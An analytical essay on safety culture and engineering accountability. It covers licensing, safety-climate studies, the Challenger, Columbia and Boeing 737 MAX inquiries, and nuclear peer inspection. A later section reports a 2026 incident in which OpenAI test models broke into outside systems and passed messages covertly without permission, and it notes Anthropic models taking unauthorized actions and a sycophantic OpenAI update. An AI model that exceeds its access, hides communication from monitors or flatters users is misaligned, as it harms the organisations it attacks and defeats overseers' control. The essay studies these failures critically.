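The main argument for licensing AI developers is that it would make an identifiable person responsible for a release. If the law had required a licensed engineer to approve OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025, and she had refused because of the testers' doubts, the company would have needed another engineer willing to risk a career. The securities study gives some reason to hope that a demanding exam would also influence people who never face discipline.

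The main difficulty is deciding what would count as misconduct. Missouri's board could compare Duncan's drawings with a building code and a standard manual on steel construction. No comparable standard existed for how much a chatbot may flatter its users, so a board could hardly have called the approval gross negligence. It could have punished an engineer who skipped the company's own tests, but that would have given the company a reason to require fewer tests. An exam in such a young field would also go out of date quickly, and a company might move the work to a country that didn't require a licence.

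Licensing could also protect established engineers more than the public, as some of civil engineers' early rules did. If only people with an approved degree could build AI systems, many capable developers would have to retrain or leave the field, and those who remained might be no more careful. A single engineer's signature might also give false comfort when hundreds of people have worked on a system that none of them fully understands.

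A narrower requirement would avoid some of these problems. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout in 2010, US regulators required licensed engineers to review and certify certain changes to the cement and casing of offshore wells, as Golden describes. A regulator could similarly require a licensed engineer to certify that an AI model had completed a fixed set of tests, and most developers would not need a license. The engineer could more easily refuse to certify if she worked for an independent firm, since an employee with shares in the AI company could lose money by delaying its product.

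## Workplace studies of safety culture

An engineer who certifies a product relies on colleagues to mention what they notice and to follow procedures when work falls behind schedule. Psychologists have spent decades studying when people do these things, mostly in factories and on building sites. Their research has a big advantage over most studies of codes and bonuses because it can compare what people say about their workplace with how many get hurt.

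### Measuring what managers put first

Organisational culture is hard to measure because it includes assumptions that people may not notice they hold. Researchers therefore usually measure safety climate, employees' shared view of how much their managers put safety before speed. *Pesticide safety training to promote sustainable practices*, a study of French farmers, calls safety climate a measurable proxy for safety culture.

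The questionnaires consist of statements that workers rate, typically from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) contains a widely used set of 16, including that the supervisor "insists we wear our protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable". *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (2003), by the same researchers, uses an older scale that includes negative statements about the supervisor. Examples are that he doesn't care how people work as long as there is no accident, and that he wants them to work faster instead of by the rules whenever pressure builds up. On a scale for builders, described in *Fostering Safety Communication among Construction Workers*, workers report whether they themselves sometimes ignore a safety rule to meet the schedule.

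Many of these statements describe a conflict between safety and something else, because such conflicts show how much safety matters in practice. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, point out that most companies have a formal policy of putting safety first, because almost everyone endorses the principle. Workers learn the real priority from what their supervisor does when following the rules would slow production.

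Researchers then average the answers within each team or company, as long as its members largely agree. If half a team gave its supervisor a 5 and the other half a 1, the average of 3 would describe nobody's view.

Zohar and Luria (2005) found that a company's overall climate affected workers' behaviour only through the climate in their own group. Groups in the same company also differed, because supervisors had some freedom in how they carried out formal procedures. A technology company's safety policy may likewise reach a developer mainly through her team leader, and a good average score for the whole company could hide a team that routinely cuts corners.

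### Do better scores mean fewer accidents?

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of what predicts safe behaviour and accidents at work. Groups with a better shared safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). Squaring the correlation suggests that climate accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in accidents between groups. Individual workers' perceptions of climate had a correlation of only −0.14 with their accidents, which corresponds to 2%.

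The group result may be stronger because a view shared by the whole team is more likely to reflect what the supervisor really does. Part of the difference may also be statistical, because most individuals have no accidents in a given year, so individual accident counts vary little and are hard to predict.

The correlation between safety climate and accidents was, if anything, stronger when the accident figures came from medical or official records than when workers reported their own accidents. For groups, it was −0.42 with records and −0.21 with self-reports, although only two samples used self-reports. This is some evidence that the correlation does not arise only because unhappy workers complain about their managers and also remember more accidents.

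Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, also compared industries. The job demands that mattered most differed by industry, while a supportive environment consistently explained the most variation.

A more serious problem is that accidents also change people's opinion of their managers. Suppose two teams have equally careful supervisors, but a worker in one breaks a leg by bad luck. Her colleagues may well decide that management doesn't care about safety. If a researcher hands out questionnaires the following month and compares the answers with the past year's injuries, her team will have both a worse safety climate and a worse injury record, even though the climate didn't cause the injury. Only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues combined followed workplaces over time.

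In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated studies that counted injuries after measuring climate from those that counted them before. The table compares their results with those of Christian and colleagues.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Group climate and accidents, in either order (Christian and colleagues) | −0.39 |
| Individual perceptions and accidents, in either order (Christian and colleagues) | −0.14 |
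| Group climate and later injuries (Beus and colleagues) | −0.24 |
| Earlier injuries and group climate (Beus and colleagues) | −0.29 |
| Earlier injuries and individual perceptions (Beus and colleagues) | −0.16 |

Past injuries predicted climate scores slightly better than climate scores predicted future injuries. The correlation of −0.24 between climate scores and later injuries is the fairest estimate of how well climate predicts injuries, and it corresponds to about 6% of the variation in injuries between groups. It is based on only 11 samples, whose results differed widely. Measuring climate before injuries doesn't prove that climate prevents them, because a dangerous job could cause both a low score and more injuries later.

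The questions can make this worse. Many questionnaires ask how dangerous the work is, and roofers will report more danger and have more falls than office clerks even if their managers are equally careful. Beus and colleagues found that questionnaires with more of these questions, which don't measure safety culture, correlated more strongly with past injuries.

One part of safety climate, workers' belief that management was committed to safety, fairly consistently predicted fewer later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. Workers' ratings of safety procedures did not predict fewer injuries, though only four samples had measured them.

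Climate scores also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. The average period was only about nine months. Managers, equipment and working methods change, so a climate score is probably a poor guide to harm that takes ten years to appear.

### Giving supervisors feedback

If climate affects safety, changing what supervisors do should change how safely their teams work. Dov Zohar, who had developed some of the first climate questionnaires, tested this in a company with 36 work groups (*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar, 2002). Researchers repeatedly interviewed workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor, and each week they told 18 of the supervisors how often those conversations were about safety. The supervisors' own managers received the same figures and made clear that safety was a high priority.

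At first, only 9% of the conversations concerned safety. The share soon rose to an average of 58%, according to a later summary by Zohar and Luria. In the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback, minor injuries fell and climate scores improved. Neither changed in the other 18 groups. The workers received no new training or bonuses.

Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method in three more companies. One was an oil refinery with 121 workers and 13 supervisors. For three months, supervisors received feedback every two weeks and set targets with their managers. Senior managers also saw the results, along with production figures indicating that the extra attention to safety had not reduced output. In the refining section, safety came up in about 35% of exchanges before the feedback began, 50% when it ended and 70% by the end of a four-month follow-up. In the canning section, the share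 rose from 25% to 40% and then 65%. The continued rise suggests that managers had come to expect the new behaviour. These figures compare each section only with its own past, so other changes at the refinery could have contributed.

Zohar and Polachek provided stronger evidence with a randomised trial at a company that built large metal structures, with 26 teams and 364 workers. They assigned half the supervisors to receive feedback. One who was about to retire declined, and they replaced him with another chosen at random.

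Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their supervisor when they last spoke. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. He saw a graph with one bar for each subject and could compare his results with the average for the other supervisors. The graduate students who ran the sessions had about an hour's training. They only asked him to choose a target for each bar, and offered no advice on what to say.

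The programme lasted 12 weeks. Workers filled in questionnaires six to eight weeks before it began and again six to eight weeks after it ended. Two outside safety consultants inspected the teams' work areas at about the same times, without knowing which supervisors had received feedback.

| Measure | Feedback group, before and after | Comparison group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
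| Workers' own rating of their safety behaviour (1 to 5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Consultants' safety rating (1 to 10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The consultants' ratings are the most convincing result, because neither the supervisors nor the workers could improve them by giving more favourable answers. The trial fits the economists' model of an engineer who divides her effort between speed and safety. When supervisors talked less about speed and more about safety, workers changed their view of what would earn approval and took more care.

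The trial covered only one company, and Zohar and Polachek reported nothing about production, so output may have fallen as safety improved. Their figures for the conversations also contain an apparent mistake. Workers rated each subject from 1 to 3, but the average scores for teamwork before the first session were 0.77 and 0.84, below the lowest possible rating. The consultants' ratings don't depend on those figures. The researchers had planned to return after a year but cancelled when the company changed owners, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

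### Codes that exist and codes that managers enforce

Research on ethics at work points in a similar direction. In a 2010 meta-analysis of unethical choices at work, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño found that merely having a code of conduct had no detectable effect, but people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code.

This could explain why showing software developers the ACM code made no clear difference to their answers in an experiment where nobody enforced the code. It also fits Beus and colleagues' finding that management's commitment predicted injuries while the quality of procedures did not.

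Comparing codes that exist with codes that managers enforce gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Companies that enforce their codes probably also hire more carefully and have more honest managers, and either difference could reduce misconduct. Still, Zohar's trials show that attention from a direct superior can change behaviour even when the written rules stay the same.

Managers can enforce a rule without punishing anyone. In the refinery, section managers told supervisors every two weeks how they compared with their colleagues, expressed approval or disapproval, and asked what had helped or got in the way. A software company could do much the same with its rule that a product must pass certain tests before release. If a manager asks about the test results every week and accepts a delay when they are bad, developers will take the rule seriously.

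### Why a safer team may record more errors

Enforcement can also backfire if it makes people afraid to report mistakes. Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, found that better-led hospital teams recorded more errors than other teams. She attributed this to their members feeling able to report them. Researchers call this psychological safety, the shared belief that speaking up will not lead to punishment or humiliation.

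Error counts can therefore rank teams in the wrong order. Suppose that one ward makes 40 errors a month and records 10 of them, while another makes 20 and records 16. The first ward looks safer, although it makes twice as many errors. Now suppose that a new head nurse on the first ward encourages people to report mistakes. Errors fall to 30 a month, but staff record 18 of them, so the ward's official error count rises by 80% even though the ward has become safer.

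Injury figures have the same weakness. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses. Some were afraid of being disciplined, and others didn't want to lose a reward. A bonus for a low injury count gives workers a reason to hide injuries, and a team bonus also gives them a reason to pressure an injured colleague to keep quiet.

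Under-reporting also makes the correlations between climate and injuries harder to interpret. If teams with a good climate report more of their injuries, the correlations understate how much harm climate prevents. But accidents also tend to lower climate scores, which inflates the correlations in studies that count past injuries. The published correlations don't show how far these two errors cancel out.

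A company that wants to know whether it is becoming safer therefore needs a measure that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report. Zohar and Polachek, for example, used outside inspectors. A software company could have an independent team plant harmless faults in a product and count how many its testers find and report. Without such a measure, a rise in the number of concerns employees raise about a product could mean that the product has got worse or that employees have become more willing to speak up.

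### Texas City and the accidents that injury figures miss

The main objection to relying on this research is based on the 2005 explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City. The refinery had good injury figures before the explosion, so managers who took these as a measure of overall safety would have concluded that the plant was doing well.

The figures could be accurate and still mislead, because a refinery can be good at preventing everyday injuries but bad at preventing explosions. The two often have different causes. Gloves, handrails and tidy floors prevent cuts and falls. Preventing an explosion, which engineers call process safety, depends on things like sound equipment, reliable alarms, and people who know what to do when a reading looks wrong.

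Improving the injury figures might even make a disaster more likely. In an invented example, a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and a 1-in-200 annual chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people. Its managers move money from maintenance to a campaign against slips and falls. Injuries drop to 20 a year, but the chance of an explosion doubles to 1 in 100, which raises the expected number of deaths from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. There is still a 99% chance of no explosion in any given year, so the added risk can easily go unnoticed. This is another case of the multitask problem.

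The objection weakens most of the evidence on safety climate, because the meta-analyses rely on accidents and injuries to workers. Beus and colleagues compared studies that counted only more serious injuries with studies that also counted minor ones. Safety climate correlated at −0.08 with later serious injuries and at −0.24 with the broader group. But the first figure came from only two small samples, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even the serious injuries were mostly things like broken bones, and a refinery may have hundreds of those for every explosion.

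Zohar and Polachek's trial has a related gap. Before the consultants' inspections, the researchers removed from the checklist every hazard that depended on senior management. This made the comparison between teams fair, since a supervisor can't replace an old machine without a budget. But it also kept the trial from detecting changes in the decisions that matter most for many large accidents, such as how much to spend on maintenance.

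But one case does not show that injuries and major accidents are unrelated. Managers who ignore small hazards may well ignore large ones too, and a pattern of minor injuries sometimes comes before a serious one. The Texas City figures are also stronger evidence about injury counts than about climate questionnaires. If asked about both, workers might rate their managers highly on protective equipment but poorly on repairing faulty alarms. At the oil refinery in the 2003 study, observers recorded whether workers grounded electrical equipment and used tools that don't produce sparks, which helps prevent fires. A company can use the same methods for process safety if it knows which precautions matter.

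### When nobody has been hurt yet

A new technology poses a harder safety problem than a refinery. Refineries have exploded before, so engineers know roughly what to inspect. A new technology might cause a kind of harm that has never occurred, and engineers then have no past cases to show them what goes wrong beforehand.

The studies of safety climate and injuries suggest that employees' opinions will be a less reliable guide when harm is slow to appear. Workers revise their view of their managers after an accident, so injuries help to correct a climate score that was too high. If the harm takes ten years to appear, nothing prompts that revision in the meantime. Staff may take several years without visible harm as proof that their company is careful, and their ratings may rise while the danger grows.

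The people answering the questions are also rarely the ones at risk. Builders have good reason to notice unsafe scaffolding, yet even they take risks with their own safety. Zohar and Luria report that failure to use available protective gear accounts for about 40% of work accidents. They attribute this to the gear's discomfort being immediate, while injury is unlikely and in the future. A developer whose product might harm strangers years from now has even less reason to put up with another month of tests.

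The equivalent of slips and falls in technology companies is crashes, security bugs and hours of downtime, which can be counted, appear quickly and annoy customers. A company might have an excellent record on all of these while its product slowly makes users dependent on it. One OpenAI update in 2025 did well on automated tests despite being sycophantic.

Companies can track whether teams take precautions, such as finishing their tests before a launch, and record what happens after an employee objects. They can collect this information before any harm occurs, but it is useful only if the precautions work. When the harm is unfamiliar, companies often have to rely on judgement to decide whether they do.

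Zohar and Polachek suggested that their feedback method could also work for ethics. Soon after developers met with their manager, a technology company could ask them how important the launch date and the risk to users had seemed in the meeting. This would cost little and would probably reveal a manager who talks about safety in public but only about deadlines in private. But it would cover only risks that somebody had already thought to discuss.

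## Accident investigations, from Challenger to OpenAI in 2026

After a serious accident, investigators can often read documents an organisation normally keeps private and question the people who wrote them. They can work out who knew what, and when, which a questionnaire on safety climate can't do. Inquiries therefore show in unusual detail how incentives, culture and professional norms affect a particular decision.

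Accident investigations can mislead, because investigators know which warning came true. Suppose staff send managers 200 warnings a year and the managers act on half of them. If one of the other 100 correctly predicts a disaster, it will look unmistakable in the inquiry's report, and readers won't see the 99 that came to nothing. Investigators also seldom study organisations that had no accident. Finding that managers were rushing to meet a deadline explains little unless managers at those organisations rush less.

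### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals should have held it in. The company Morton Thiokol made the boosters for NASA, the US space agency.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone to wait for warmer weather, because cold stiffens the rubber seals. They did not want to launch with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's managers objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff then broke off the call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering,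 to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, reconstructed this exchange within months. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who gave final approval had not heard about the engineers' objections.

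Luegenbiehl and Davis argued that an engineer can refuse unsafe work "as an engineer" if the whole profession would do the same. Lund opposed the Challenger launch as long as he judged it as an engineer. But four managers made the decision, and the engineers who still objected had no vote, so the norm could not stop the launch even though every engineer in the room shared it.

The engineers had also weakened their own case. People on the call compared only the earlier flights with seal damage, some of which took place in warm weather. The commission looked at all 24 flights with usable records. Seals were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, a split that extreme would occur by chance about once in 300 times. Leaving out the undamaged flights hid the link between temperature and damage, and inquiries that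 leave out organisations without accidents risk the same mistake.

### How damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule.

Engineers first found a damaged seal in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. They studied it and decided the joint still had a margin of safety, and the shuttle kept flying. Later damage was sometimes worse, but each time it seemed only slightly worse than what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The design allowed for no damage at all, so the seals of 1985 would have alarmed an outsider who compared them with the design, but the engineers were comparing them with the seals from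 the last few flights.

Vaughan also found that a professional norm worked against caution. NASA expected engineers to support their claims with numbers, which usually protects against wishful thinking. Boisjoly had photographs of soot that had blown past the seals on the coldest earlier flight, but he couldn't calculate how much worse the leak would be at the next morning's launch. People who warn of long-term harms often can't quantify them either. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had no measurements to support their unease about the sycophantic update, and the company launched it.

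The commission's account and Vaughan's suggest different remedies. A large enough penalty might have stopped managers if they knowingly traded safety for a customer's goodwill, but it would have done much less if they believed the risk was acceptable. Both accounts may be partly right. Schedule pressure helps explain why nobody grounded the shuttle while engineers redesigned the joint, and habit helps explain why so few people felt they were gambling.

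NASA redesigned the joint, but its managers again grew used to a known fault. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and seven more astronauts died. During the launch, insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank and made a hole in the wing. The shuttle's specifications did not allow for such strikes, yet foam had come off in more than 80% of the launches for which NASA had pictures. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers had begun to see foam as a maintenance problem.

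While the shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of its wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) noted that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal rule was to require proof that it was safe. The board concluded that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam that struck the wing. NASA was working towards a deadline of 19 February 2004 for part of the International Space Station, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it.

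A second accident of the same kind, 17 years later and with mostly different people in charge, is better evidence about culture than a single accident, because it is harder to blame on one manager's bad judgement. But Vaughan helped write the board's report, so the report isn't a fully independent test of her theory. NASA also flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a crew, presumably with much the same culture. Such a culture may greatly raise the risk of disaster even if almost every mission succeeds.

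### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had developed the aircraft in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model.

A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots who already flew the older 737 needed simulator training for the new one. This gave Boeing an unusually clear incentive to describe the new software as minor, because any feature that seemed important enough to require training could cost the company a large sum.

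The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who check aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. In it, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Because the survey came two years before the first crash, hindsight can't have influenced the answers. The figures would be more informative if another manufacturer had asked its staff the same questions.

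Congress later ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture by outside experts, who read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed over 250 people. Their February 2024 report described a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety, and found that staff doubted they could report problems without retaliation. The experts examined how the company normally worked rather than the causes of one accident, so they avoided part of the hindsight problem.

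Seven weeks before the report came out, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts and not put them back. Nobody died, but after five years of promising reform, Boeing had evidently not fixed that part of its production line.

Boeing then changed its bonuses, basing 60% of the annual award in its airliner division on safety and quality. The award had previously depended mainly on financial results. Employees also filed several times as many reports through the company's internal system in early 2024 as a year earlier, which may be a good sign, as in Edmondson's hospital teams.

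Results so far are hard to interpret. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague to approve an aircraft that didn't meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time. The violations came before the new bonuses, so they aren't evidence of whether the bonuses work. In October 2025 the FAA let Boeing raise production from 38 aircraft a month to 42 after reviewing its factories, which suggests inspectors had seen improvement.

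### OpenAI's ignored and lost warnings

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards. According to 杨's Chinese summary of the investigation, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns, but needed to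 improve faster.

In *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, 杨 reports a different explanation for the lack of monitoring from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki said the company already had tools that could detect what its models intended to do, but had not applied them to this test because it underestimated the model. OpenAI estimates in its technical report that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

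If Pachocki is right, OpenAI had the tools to monitor the test but had chosen to use them elsewhere. The two employees therefore seem to have complained about a real problem. This doesn't prove that a better answer to their emails would have prevented the break-ins, since the published accounts don't say whether the employees asked for these tools or had this test in mind. Readers also know about these two warnings because of what happened later, and don't know how many others executives received that spring.

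Other warnings came from the tests themselves. The table follows what staff noticed and did, mostly as OpenAI's report tells it.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The significance had not reached the leaders handling incidents by early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
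| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that models had taken control of an internal system | They took the system offline and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | | Security tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nothing | The models broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led responders to the models | They stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the channel the models had used to communicate. At least two groups of staff had relevant information. The late-May team had seen the models communicating, and the responders to the June alert had identified the channel. The responders repaired a technical fault, and testing resumed two days after they found it.

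The NASA officials who approved the launch had also not heard the engineers' objections. But Vaughan's account of normalisation fits OpenAI less well. The people at NASA who kept accepting damaged seals had seen the damage for years, whereas OpenAI's warnings came over about six weeks and some of the people making decisions hadn't seen them. The closest parallel is 27 June, when the on-call staff knew the models were behaving strangely and advised that the test could continue.

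OpenAI's explanation is that the behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents, so recognising it could require several specialist teams. The company conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several of these signals.

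Outside investigators did not examine most of these decisions. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They had considerable access, including conversations with staff and about 1,300 records of what the models did. But the period they analysed began on 7 July, when testing resumed, after the emails, the late-May observations and the decision of 27 June.

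OpenAI's report covers some of that earlier time but concentrates on technical lessons, and says the company is reviewing its response processes separately. The Rogers commission, by contrast, questioned managers and engineers in public hearings, which is how the remark about the two hats became public. What the public knows about OpenAI executives' thinking comes mostly from emails that a newspaper has seen. More may emerge, because Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August.

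### Pauses and new rules

Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that after the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. Tests had also suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have hacking abilities at the "critical" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards while such a model is still in development.

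Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that no single event had led to the pause. He cited a series of research findings as abilities improved faster than expected, and said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. That may be true, but OpenAI paused after the break-ins had become public, so the pause doesn't show that it would have stopped without them.

The new procedures may remain in place after the pause ends. Staff receive severe alerts from automated monitors at any hour and may end the test themselves. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The company also plans to specify who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it.

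This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's and Columbia's engineers faced. Under such a rule, uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop. But the rule might not have helped the two employees, because they were complaining that monitoring was missing, and a monitor that isn't running can't raise an alert. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had extended monitoring to all internal uses of its models that involve tools. If the monitors work, this would close much of the gap, but acting on a concern about an unmonitored danger would still depend on an executive's willingness to delay a launch.

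Anthropic also paused some work after disclosing three incidents of its own in July. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. Most of that training had resumed by September. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

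Moving 150 engineers away from products was costly. But Anthropic had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, and it changed course only after accidents. By contrast, Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay Anthropic announced in November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). By then, though, both companies had spent months under public scrutiny.

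### Three dismissals and a resignation

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead a programme on making the case that models are safe.

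Their accounts differ from the company's and concern separate events. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the company's technicians to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been talking with people at other companies about limits on AI models that are hard to monitor. The three's joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. All three deny leaking a story to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's models.

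OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the investigation. The company had not disclosed its specific reasons for the dismissals (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Without them, outsiders can't tell whether it punished people for safety work or enforced ordinary rules on confidential information. A company that builds powerful AI systems has good reasons for such rules, though the three former employees also have an incentive to describe their own conduct favourably.

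The letter says that former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. If they believe OpenAI dismissed Korbak for his contact with METR, they may avoid such contact even if OpenAI had a legitimate reason for dismissing him. The letter's claim about this fear rests on what three dismissed people heard from others, and a confidential survey of OpenAI's staff would be much better evidence.

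The three asked OpenAI to set out exactly how employees may work with outside safety groups. This would be useful under either version of events, because clear rules protect secrets and help staff know what they can safely discuss. They also asked OpenAI not to adopt designs that make models harder to monitor, and to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors in the company.

David Robinson had resigned shortly before the letter appeared. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped write its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for the Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he wrote that the company was moving from one launch to the next without the care its systems needed. He criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, according to a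 Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

Robinson objects, much as Vaughan did, that a company that learns from problems after release will treat each manageable problem as evidence that its method works, until one is too large to manage. His role gave him a good view of the launches, but he is one person who left, and colleagues who stayed may have seen them differently. In OpenAI's defence, it did pause, though after a failure, as one would expect from a company that works by trial and error.

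### Why peer inspection worked in nuclear power

Robinson wants AI companies to adopt safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power. Boeing's history shows that such safeguards can fail inside a single company. The American nuclear industry did better after 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident released little radiation, but the companies that owned reactors feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his history of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this shared fear.

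Within nine months the companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other plants, spend about two weeks at a site. They watch people work, compare the plant with the best in the industry and grade it. The institute kept its reports private but shared the grades with the companies' chief executives at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others.

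According to Rees, this created a professional norm that had barely existed before. Executives who had thought of a reactor as just another way to boil water began to treat nuclear safety as a separate responsibility. Inspectors who ran reactors themselves were also hard to dismiss as ignorant outsiders.

Disapproval from peers did not always make a company change. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's board a severe criticism of its management, and the top executives left. Rees describes the regulator as a gorilla in the closet, whose presence made companies take the inspectors' advice seriously.

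Insurance gave reactor owners another reason to listen to the institute. They jointly own the insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires members to belong to the institute and considers their grades when setting premiums. A federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at any plant costs the public more than that plant's own insurance will pay. The law partly solves Shavell's problem of harm that exceeds a company's assets, since the owners together can pay far more than one could alone. It also gives each owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

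The industry's record improved. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. The regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the peer inspections. The inspections didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The owner had persuaded the regulator to let it delay an inspection shutdown by several weeks.

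AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's reasons to cooperate, because an accident at one company can lead to investigations and new laws that affect them all. Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed incidents around the time of OpenAI's, and Anthropic agreed to an independent review by METR. But electricity companies in the 1980s mostly served separate regions, so they lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they trained operators. An engineer from one AI company who spent two weeks inside another would learn secrets worth a lot of money.

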